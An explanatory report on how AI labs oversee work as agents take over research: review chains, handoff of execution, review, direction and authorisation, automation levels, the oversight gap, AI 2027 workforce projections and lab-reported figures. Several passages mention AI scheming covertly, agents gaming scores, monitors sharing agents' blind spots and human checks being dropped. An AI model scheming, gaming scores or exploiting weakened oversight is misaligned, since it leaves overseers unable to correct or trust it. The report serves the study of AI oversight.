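# Organisational oversight when AI agents do most of the work inside AI labs

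## How an AI lab checks its work, and what agents change

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. AI R&D is the research and engineering a lab does to build its next models. It includes choosing ideas, writing code, assembling data, running experiments and analysing the results. People used to do nearly all of this work, but AI agents now do a growing part of it. Agents are AI models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or other agents. Labs now publicly acknowledge running tens of thousands of agents at any given time, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research.

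Organisational oversight is how a company checks its own work. It covers who reads the work, who can object to it, who has to approve it and who can stop it. AI labs took much of their oversight from ordinary software companies and added checks for dangerous models. These arrangements are based on the assumptions that people produce the work at a human pace and that other people can follow it. Agents put both assumptions in doubt, and this happens largely out of public view because the agents are deployed internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. A model can stay at this stage for a long time. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it.

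### One change in a lab of people

An engineer might make a small change to speed up the training of a model that is learning to program by reinforcement learning. A scoring program runs a long list of tests on each of the model's answers, and training shifts the model towards whatever scores well. Running every test is slow, so the engineer decides to run only a sample. If her sample leaves out the wrong tests, the model will learn to write code that passes the sample but fails elsewhere, and nothing will crash to reveal the mistake. Stix and colleagues count mistakes of this sort among the origins of misalignment, in which a system's goals depart from what its developers intended.

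Labs describe the upper levels of their checking procedure in safety policies but publish much less about the lower levels, so any full account has to be pieced together from different sources. Checking begins with the person who makes a change. She knows why she chose her tests, and she tries the change on a small training run. Her check draws on her understanding of the change, but it is weakened by her wanting the change to work.

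She then opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared codebase, and a colleague reads it before it goes in. The colleague needs enough understanding to ask what the sample omits, and enough time to ask. He is only partly independent, since he probably sits on the same team, but he can withhold approval. Anthropic's public log of changes to its safety policy (2026) lists security measures the company planned in October 2024, including mandatory code review on production code and multi-party authorisation, under which no one person can grant access alone. The stated purpose of these measures was to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a review that does this could still miss a badly chosen sample.

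The manager seldom reads the code. She asks whether the experiment deserves the computing time and whether the result looks plausible, and she relies on what she knows of the two engineers. Later, a safety team tests the trained model for dangerous capabilities and bad behaviour. The team is valuable because it is independent of the people who want to ship, and it needs time to work between the end of training and the release. Because it tests the model rather than the change, it will notice the faulty sample only if one of its tests happens to provoke the habit the model learned from that sample.

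Someone then has to decide whether to release the model. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could anonymously report suspected breaches. Leaders and board members have the least contact with the work and judge it from documents that other people wrote, but they have the most power to stop it. In August 2026, for example, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments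 and monitoring, and it held back its largest planned run.

The last set of checks comes from outside the lab. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects members of the company's board, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, covers the reviewers' selection, timing and access. Regulators read what the law requires a lab to publish. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. External checks are the most independent, but they tend to happen late. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), current rules require little disclosure about internal development and use, and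 most obligations begin when a company releases a system externally. If the lab keeps the model with the faulty scoring for its own use, outsiders may never examine it.

People higher up this chain have more independence and power but understand less of the work. Nobody above the peer reviewer is likely to read the line of code that picks the sample, so the lab depends almost entirely on two engineers to catch an error of this kind.

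### The same change with agents

In a lab where agents do the work and review it first, the engineer asks an agent to make scoring faster without making it worse. The agent reads the codebase, chooses sampling, writes the change, runs a small training experiment and drafts a summary. Another agent reviews the pull request and asks for corrections, which the first agent makes. An AI model called a monitor reads the agents' transcripts (the full records of what they read, wrote and did) and looks for suspicious behaviour. The engineer comes back to a summary, passed tests and a favourable review.

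The organisation chart looks the same, but the lower checks no longer have the same basis. No one on the staff wrote the code, so no one already knows why the sample includes these tests and not others. The engineer can probably find out from the transcript, but that takes extra work that wasn't needed when engineers wrote the code themselves. The reviewing agent has plenty of time and may know the codebase better than any colleague, but its independence is harder to judge. Pistillo and colleagues point out that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee, and the same worry applies to a reviewer built on the same model as the agent that wrote the code.

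Labs differ in how much humans still read at this point. In April 2025 Stix and colleagues described review and agreement by a human engineer as the current best practice for AI-written code, and warned that AI systems might generate code faster than engineers could review it. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents also do some of the safety team's work, generating data and environments for testing models and summarising, filtering and analysing the findings. People such as Responsible Scaling Officers, chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees still make the release decision. The remaining human checks are therefore the original request, whatever reading the engineer does before approving the merge, the examination of selected transcripts that a monitor has flagged, and the decisions at the top. The people making those top-level decisions already relied on documents, but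 now there may be nobody below them who has read the underlying work.

### Four functions and six levels

Several jobs are passing from people to agents at different speeds, so "automation" is too imprecise a word for this shift. Pistillo and colleagues call the gradual transfer "handoff", and their analysis yields four functions that can be handed to agents.

Execution means doing the work itself, which includes writing research code, preparing training data and supplying the scores in reinforcement learning. Review means watching agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their goals, plans and results. Direction-setting means deciding which research questions to pursue and which experiments to run. Authorisation means approving steps that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if the decision were wrong, such as starting a costly training run, deploying a model or weakening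 the oversight of agents. In the example, writing the sampling code is execution, reading it is review, deciding that scoring speed was worth attention is direction-setting, and launching the big training run with the new scoring program is authorisation. Pistillo and colleagues regard handoff as complete only when agents have the capability and the authority to do all four kinds of work without people.

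Labs and researchers have begun to describe how far AI has automated a given task using a scale from *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. O*NET is a database of about 1,000 occupations in the US economy, which economists use to study automation. Its entry for computer research scientists is too general to show much about a lab, so Epoch AI drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. Epoch AI's researchers rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far they thought current AI automates it. Others now write these ratings as automation levels AL0 to AL5.

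| Level | Epoch AI's term | Division of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text; people work as they did before |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives it and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces |
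| AL4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI concedes that the ratings are "quite subjective". The levels are also hard to use for studying oversight because they mix the four functions together. AL2 includes a person who reviews everything and AL4 a person who approves the output, but the scale doesn't measure how well that person does it. A task stays at AL4 whether an engineer spends an hour on the sampled tests or clicks "approve" after ten seconds, though in the second case the lab is close to AL5 without having decided to move there.

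This ambiguity affects how people interpret the figures. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues take the growth of AL4 work at Anthropic, to 26% by August 2026, to mean that safety assessments and deployment decisions are increasingly passing to agents. In the body of the report, they conclude that decision-making is the least advanced part of handoff and that consequential go/no-go decisions remain under human control. The conclusion in the body is more accurate, since AL4 by definition includes a person's approval. Their two cautions about the scale are more convincing than the claim in their summary. A company-wide average can hide a line of research in which agents lead every task. Epoch AI's list also includes decisions such as which experiment to run next, but no safety-critical ones such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

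### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines a person or body as having oversight of AI R&D to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it. This definition helps in judging whether a lab that uses agents has enough oversight, which the functions and levels do not settle. Under it, an engineer overseeing the scoring change must both understand the change and be able to block it.

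Chan and colleagues define oversight demand as the amount of oversight the process needs, and the oversight gap as that demand minus the oversight the process actually gets. They define oversight capacity separately, as the oversight a lab could achieve with its expertise, staff and tools, because a lab may leave capacity unused to save money or through negligence.

An invented example shows how the parts interact. Suppose a team's agents open 400 pull requests a week and each needs half an hour of careful reading, so demand is 200 hours. The team's five engineers have 50 hours available for review but spend only 40, which leaves a gap of 160 hours. Using their full capacity would close only 10 hours of it. If the agents double their output, the gap rises to 360 hours. A tool that could reliably review three quarters of the doubled load would replace 300 hours of reading and cut the gap to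 60, lower than before the doubling. That result depends on the tool's reviews being good enough to replace careful reading. Hours are also a poor measure of understanding. Chan and colleagues don't try to calculate the gap, because people disagree about how much oversight is worthwhile. They consider only what widens or narrows it.

Several things increase the demand for oversight. Agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per week than people do. They may make more errors, because they lack the ability, someone has tampered with their training data, or they have learned to game a score. If AI progress speeds up, each decision also matters more, because the next model may be a bigger jump than the last.

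Meanwhile, a lab's capacity for oversight can shrink. If it needs fewer researchers, it has fewer people to check the work, and those who stay may lose the hands-on knowledge of the code that lets an engineer spot a bad sample. Time pressure also makes people careless, and results may become harder to follow, for instance if they rest on new mathematics.

Chan and colleagues take equally seriously the possibility that agents will make oversight easier or less necessary. Agents leave far more complete records than people do, and a lab can monitor them continuously, which would be impractical and hardly acceptable with staff. AI tools might review work better or more cheaply than people, and more capable agents might make fewer mistakes. If agents take over routine coding, researchers could spend the time saved on oversight. Chan and colleagues add that researchers could equally spend it making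 models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight again.

They compare the hopeful case to programming languages. Hardly anyone now writes in assembly, which is close to the code a processor executes, and higher-level languages have let people build more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. The comparison is a fair reply to the view that oversight means reading every line, but it applies only partly to agents. A compiler, the program that translates higher-level code, follows fixed rules that many users have tested, whereas an agent asked to speed up scoring chooses what to give up for speed. Which of these effects is larger is an empirical question, and Chan and colleagues propose metrics for it because they found little data on the consequences of automation.

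### How the question arose

When Apollo Research published *AI Behind Closed Doors* in April 2025, the discussion was mostly about the future. Stix and colleagues cited Google's use of AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code, and a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might write essentially all code within a year. But they acknowledged that they had almost no public evidence of what AI systems could do inside the labs, or under whose supervision. They were particularly worried that a lab would unknowingly automate its research with a scheming system, one that covertly pursues misaligned goals, and that a company or a few people within it would accumulate power unseen. They proposed that an Internal Deployment Team evaluate each model before staff could use it, and that an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, preferably made up of outside experts, decide whether to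 allow its use, by whom and for what purpose.

By November 2026 agents were working inside AI labs, and a partly overlapping group at Apollo Research was asking which functions people still held. Pistillo and colleagues explain the shift of work from people to agents with Amdahl's law, a result from 1960s computer design on the limit to how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. Suppose the scoring change once took ten days, eight for execution and two for human review and approval. If agents cut execution to half a day, the whole process takes two and a half days, and the human steps make up 80% of it. Speeding up execution further could save at most half a day, while removing the human steps would save two days. Each advance in execution therefore adds to the pressure to remove the remaining human checks, especially at a lab that believes its competitors are dropping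 theirs. A lab can still decide to accept the delay, as OpenAI did for two weeks in August.

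## Projections of the agent workforce

A lab's human checks come under more pressure as the lab becomes able to run more agents and as those agents work faster. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario about a fictional lab called OpenBrain, contains the best-known projection of both. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario, has revised its forecast dates several times since publishing it in April 2025.

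### From chips to agents

Forecasters project an agent workforce by dividing the computing power a lab can spare for agents by the amount one agent uses. They then adjust this head count for speed and skill, because an agent may think much faster than a person and may be more or less skilled.

The example below takes most of its assumptions from the scenario *AI 2027*. In the scenario, OpenBrain's data centres in late 2025 are equal to 2.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that forecasters use as a unit of computing power. In June 2027 the lab devotes 6% of its computing power to running agents. *AI 2027* assumes that humans think at ten words a second, that the agents of March 2027 work 30 times faster, and that four of those agents are equal in skill to one of the best human coders. The output of each chip, 500 words a second shared among the agents it serves, is a round number invented for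 this example.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for agents | 6% of 2.5 million | 150,000 chips |
| Total output | 500 words a second per chip | 75 million words a second |
| Agents at work | 300 words a second per agent | 250,000 agents |
| Adjustment for speed | 30 times human speed | 7.5 million people's worth of thinking |
| Adjustment for skill | four agents to one top coder | about 1.9 million top coders |

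If a chip produced only 250 words a second, every figure below the first row would halve. The lab could also run the same chips differently. At 30 words a second per agent, three times human speed, it would have 2.5 million agents producing the same amount of text. (In practice chips usually give up some total output to serve each agent faster, so the slower workforce would get slightly more done.)

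The size of the workforce also depends on whether one counts open sessions or only the agents working at a given moment. Anthropic, which had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, says that sessions of its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, as Pistillo and colleagues report. A waiting agent uses hardly any computing power. If the agents in the example worked a fifth of the time, the same chips could support 1.25 million open sessions, and the lab could accurately report either that number or the number of agents working at once.

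Both numbers have to be divided by the number of employees to be much use for judging oversight. A lab with 3,000 staff and 250,000 working agents would have about 83 agents for each employee. If the agents worked at 30 times human speed, each employee would be responsible for as much thinking as 2,500 people do.

### OpenBrain's staff, month by month

The scenario describes the human staff's work as well as the agents'. In the table, the pace of progress is how fast the lab improves its algorithms compared with how fast it would without AI.

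| Month in 2027 | Agents | Pace of progress | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2, no total given | 3 times | Every researcher manages a team of agents |
| March | 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at 30 times human speed | 4 times | Engineers manage agents; researchers judge what is worth studying |
| June | 250,000 copies of Agent-3 | 10 times | The best researchers give high-level feedback; most other staff can't usefully contribute |
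| September | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed | 50 times | People can barely follow the work |

Between March and September, the number of copies grows by only half. The total amount of thinking, measured as copies multiplied by speed, grows by a factor of 2.5, from the equivalent of 6 million people to 15 million. The pace of progress grows more than twelvefold, so most of that gain has to come from better agents, which OpenBrain's agent count would not show. The size of the workforce can also overstate progress. In March, a coding workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times, makes progress only four times faster, because coding soon stops being what limits the research.

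OpenBrain's staff lose the ability to check the agents' work well before they lose the right to direct it. By April they need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one, so the lab has the older Agent-2 help supervise it. This keeps the human workload manageable, but Agent-2 is less capable than the model it reviews. By June the researchers work in shifts to keep up, and they propose ideas only to learn that the agents tested them three weeks earlier. Removing the humans would still halve the pace of research, so the lab has reason to keep them, but for their research judgement rather than their value as a check on the agents. In September the same problem recurs as Agent-3 struggles to oversee Agent-4, and the staff's role is now roughly that of a company's board of directors.

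The authors presented this as one possible future. They considered 2027 the most likely year for such events, but their median dates were somewhat later, and they thought the 2027 part could plausibly run about five times slower or faster. They also considered their forecasts through 2026 much better grounded than the later ones, which make up nearly all of the table.

### How the forecast has fared

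*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, early 2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure is an average across categories, chosen because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the predictions one by one gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85% by mid-2025.

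Uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to a lab's research, is the measure most directly relevant to an agent workforce. The scenario's forecast of it received a grade of only 17%, which critics on the blog Second Thoughts highlighted. One of the scenario's authors replied that the grade was so low mostly because the team had changed its mind about the absolute level of uplift, and much less because of how fast uplift was growing. The reply is reasonable, but it implies that the scenario's starting estimate was too high. By the end of 2025, the authors' estimate of uplift had only reached the level they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

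At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far better than people at every intellectual task) would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With an allowance for slower growth in computing power and staff, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Since then the dates have moved earlier. The main milestone in these forecasts was the "automated coder", the point at which a lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These estimates relied heavily on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities,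 publishes the standard measurements.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows how much such forecasts depend on their assumptions. The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, and changing only the one for whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI R&D around 2032.

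By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had found a method they preferred, which they used in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up engineers, and they estimated how long uplift minus one takes to double. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, uplift minus one is 0.5. One doubling makes them twice as fast, and the next makes them three times as fast. The forecasters projected further doublings until uplift reached the level an automated coder would provide. The new method shortened their timelines only slightly.

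The large revision came in November, after METR investigated Anthropic with deep access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

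They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development down. They define this as roughly the point at which a lab would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods give a spread of dates:

- Extending the recent improvement in research taste, meaning judgement about what to study and which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027.
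- Extending Anthropic's shares of work at each automation level gives late 2027.
- Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of the AI Futures Model that reproduce a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 gives a median of February 2027. Requiring the runs to match a slower pace in May as well pushes the date back.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of these methods draw on METR's one estimate or on Anthropic's own figures. Self-reports may also be unreliable. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 coding tools, open-source developers took longer when they could use AI, although those tools are now old. Lifland and colleagues say they published in a hurry and could not determine why their earlier model had gone wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI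 in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report. Outsiders would need that analysis most to judge whether a twofold speed-up can become a tenfold one.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He says Lifland's median had been about 2030. A shift of three years, prompted mainly by one report, suggests that the evidence for any particular date was never very strong.

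### Amdahl's law and the time people hold

A larger or faster workforce does not speed up a lab in proportion, and Amdahl's law gives the limit. Let a project take one unit of time, with people holding a share *p* of it. Agents take over the rest, 1 − *p*, and do it *s* times faster. The project now takes *p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*, so

speed-up = 1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*).

As the agents get faster, the time their work takes shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*p*, where *p* is the share of the original elapsed time taken up by people's work. If that share is 20%, no number of agents can give more than a fivefold speed-up, and if it is 5%, the limit is twentyfold.

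| Share of time people hold | Agents 10 times faster | Agents 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If a lab in the top left cell makes its agents another ten times faster, its figure rises from 3.6 to 4.8. If it instead keeps them at the same speed and hands them half of the work its people still do, the figure rises to 5.3. The advantage of handing over more work grows as agents get faster, and review is an obvious candidate. Pistillo and colleagues report that labs also expect that an early lead in using AI to build AI could become a lasting one.

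Claude's 80% waiting time is a figure for single sessions, so using it in the formula may understate how much a project would gain from faster agents. The formula would limit the speedup to 25%. But an engineer with ten sessions open leaves most of them waiting at any moment, and this waiting may delay her project very little.

The law also assumes that the human share is fixed. If agents use their speed to produce more changes and people still read every one, the human share grows and the lab slows down. The lab can shrink that share without dropping any checks by adding reviewers who can work in parallel.

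Waiting for experiments also limits how much agents can speed up a lab. Suppose human work takes 20% of a project's time and experiments take another 30%. Infinitely fast agents would then double the lab's speed, and removing the people as well would raise it only to 3.3 times its original level. OpenBrain faces this limit in September 2027, when 300,000 agents thinking 50 times faster than people yield only a 50-fold gain because experiments use up the chips. A lab short of chips therefore gains less from dropping human review than the simple version of the law implies.

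### The case for slower change

Some observers doubt that agents inside labs are improving as fast as the forecasts require. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the forecasts with data released by OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and that the tasks agents can handle are much shorter in real research than on benchmarks. From June to October 2026, the length of task that agents inside OpenAI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's chart would predict. Naam's explanation is that benchmarks use only tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of what researchers do.

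This is the strongest evidence against the November forecast because it comes from actual work inside labs. But the forecast depends mainly on a study of Anthropic, and Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because he thinks the company has not released data of comparable quality. Both may be right about the labs they describe.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, puts the time horizon at 50% reliability about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify than on METR's standard tasks. On randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's. An agent that manages ten-hour tasks on METR's measure would thus manage 200-hour tasks where checking is easy and tasks of about three to five hours in a lab's ordinary work. These figures make Naam's point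 more precise, but Redwood did not find the gap on internal tasks to be growing quickly, whereas Naam argues that the distance between forecasts and real work widens every month.

For oversight, differences in how fast agents improve at each kind of task may matter more than their average rate of improvement. If agents advance fastest where a program can check the result, people will increasingly be left with the work that is hardest to check. The average human review could then take longer than before, even if a lab has automated most of its tasks.

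### What agents can do and what labs let them do

Most of these forecasts concern capability, and even the milestones that mention dismissing staff are measures of capability. The definition of a superhuman AI researcher compares a lab with no people to a lab with no AI. A real lab can have both, so it could pass the milestone and still require a person to approve every large training run. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* likewise lists the arrival of a particular capability separately from when people are in practice out of the loop.

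The labs' own targets should be read with the same care. Pistillo and colleagues write that AI companies expect handoff to be complete in 2027 or 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the target for building an automated AI researcher, but a company that built one would still have to decide which of the system's decisions needed human approval. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has come closer to forecasting handoff. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he put the chance of an AI system building its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. His figures combine the chance that the agents will be good enough with the chance that somebody will let them proceed alone.

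Labs could delegate work to agents well after the agents become capable of it. The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown but calls for one, which implies that labs have a choice. Labs could also delegate work before agents are capable of it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a lab's admission that its teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. A team that does this has handed over part of its review, whether or not its agents are good enough to do it.

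## What the labs report about the work agents do

Most of the public evidence on how much work labs have handed to agents comes from the labs themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which covers the company's code. Its September paper, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright, gives figures on the company's agents and on how far they have automated its research. OpenAI reported on how much its researchers use agents in the same month. Its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, adds estimates of how often agents finish a task unaided.

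The main figures count very different things.

| Lab and date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | over 80% | Share of lines merged into production code that the company can attribute to its model Claude |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | over 90% | Share of merged code that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Lines merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
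| Anthropic, August 2026 | about 30,000 | Agents doing research and engineering at any one time on the most-used internal platform |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | Share of AI R&D at AL4, where AI "leads" |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | over 90% | Share of AI R&D at AL3 or above |
| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 | Agent workdays per human workday in the research organisation |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | 5.7 | The same ratio |
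| OpenAI, six months to September 2026 | over half | Share of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in which a person stepped in at least once |
| Google, by April 2025 | over a quarter | Share of new code that AI generated |

Google's figure, which Stix and colleagues cited in April 2025, is too old to compare with the others. It also measures code that AI generates, which is a looser category than code that engineers merge.

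### Shares and lines of code

Anthropic's share of AI-written code is easy to misread because two figures of about 90% measure different things. In June the company's leaders estimated that Claude wrote at least 90% of its code, including scripts and experimental code. The Decoder reported this estimate under the headline *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The figure of over 80% covers only lines merged into production. Anthropic considers it conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code generated by other programs. The November figure of about 90%, which Pistillo and colleagues quote from a model announcement, also covers merged code, so it should be compared with the 80% figure. The share of merged code has little room left to rise and will soon stop being a useful measure of change.

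The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although the paper's introduction gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In October 2025, Redwood Research similarly argued that even if AI wrote 90% of a lab's code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

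Coding is only one part of research, so extra code is worth less and less unless the rest of the work keeps up. Economists describe such cases with a production function, a formula for the output that a given mix of inputs yields. One of the simplest is the Cobb–Douglas function,

research output = (code)^*a* × (other work)^(1 − *a*),

where *a* is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If *a* is one half and other work stays the same, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8 times the research. If coding took up only 30% of the time, the gain is about 1.9 times.

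The answer depends less on this formula than one might expect. Suppose extra code were worthless without a proportional increase in other work. Researchers who once spent half their time coding could at best double their other work by moving all of that time to it, so they would have a use for only twice as much code. They in fact wrote eight times as much, which suggests that the extra code is worth something to them, provided they spend their time sensibly.

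Growth in lines of code may overstate growth in useful work. Researchers may write code of little value because doing so with an agent is easy and often enjoyable, and because colleagues can see code more easily than thinking. Agents may also use more lines for the same job. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 tools, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. The next table discounts the growth in code for these effects, assuming that coding once took half of researchers' time. The 1.8 in the second row is near the middle of METR's range, and the assumptions in the third row are guesses.

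| Assumption about the new code | Useful code | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| Agents use 1.8 times as many lines for the same function | 4.4 times | 2.1 times |
| Agents use 1.5 times as many lines, and half of what they add is nearly worthless | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |

A lab's progress depends on computing power as well as on its researchers' output, so even a correct figure for researchers would not measure the speedup of the whole lab. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. It also estimated that the gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double the company's overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos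 actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that conversion and guesses that speeding up the staff fivefold would be enough. On that guess, a true fourfold gain would have brought Anthropic close to double its old pace by March. METR's outside estimate put it there only in October, so the poll was probably too optimistic.

The number of lines matters for oversight even when the lines add nothing to progress, because somebody has to either read them or merge them unread. If engineers merge eight times as much code and want to review it as carefully as before, they have to read eight times as much, whether research has sped up by a factor of 2.8 or 1.6. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

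### Anthropic's automation index

The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's prototype R&D Automation Index. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how the index was built. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records of July 2026, including Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then researched how staff carry out the tasks and how much AI contributes, and a separate instance of Claude assigned the automation levels.

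Claude therefore rated Claude's share of the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A rater working from written records could overstate AI's share by crediting an agent with a choice that an engineer made in conversation, or understate it by missing help from AI that nobody wrote down. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic believes other labs could reproduce the index with their own data and have a third party validate it. One simple check would be to have engineers rate a sample of the tasks they did without seeing Claude's ratings.

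The rise from under 1% in February to 26% in August also depends on where the boundaries between the scale's levels fall. In August, over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3, one step below the level Anthropic highlighted. When an agent improves just enough that an engineer no longer has to join the pieces together, a whole category of work moves up to AL4. The share at AL4 can therefore jump or stall while daily work changes gradually.

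A person still supervises and approves work at AL4, so the 26% does not show that high-level decisions are passing to agents. The summary and body of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* are inconsistent on this point. A footnote on AL4 by Pistillo and colleagues offers a more defensible reading, which is that people plausibly no longer have to make the granular decisions on the way to a goal.

Small decisions can still do serious damage. In the example of the slow scoring program, the engineer chose the goal and could block the change, but the agent decided to run a sample of the tests and picked which ones to keep, and the error was in that choice. Humans can make every large decision at a lab even when none of them made, or fully understood, the small one that spoiled the next model.

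### Agent workdays and unaided tasks

OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous operation as one agent workday and compares its agents' total with the hours its researchers work. In June 2026 the agents' total was still lower, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By mid-August it was 3.1 times the researchers' total, and by the November report 5.7 times. The latest ratio amounts to about 46 hours of agent work for each eight-hour human day, equivalent to nearly two agents running around the clock for every researcher.

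Few researchers are close to that average. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth at least 16. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The agents' output is therefore concentrated among a minority of staff, who have no more time to read it than their colleagues do.

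Agent time is a poor guide to how much reading a lab needs to do. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. They produced 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. But a program checked the proof, so nobody had to read most of that text to find out whether the proof was valid. Forty-six hours of agent work on redesigning a training method might need far more human attention than the entire Navier–Stokes run.

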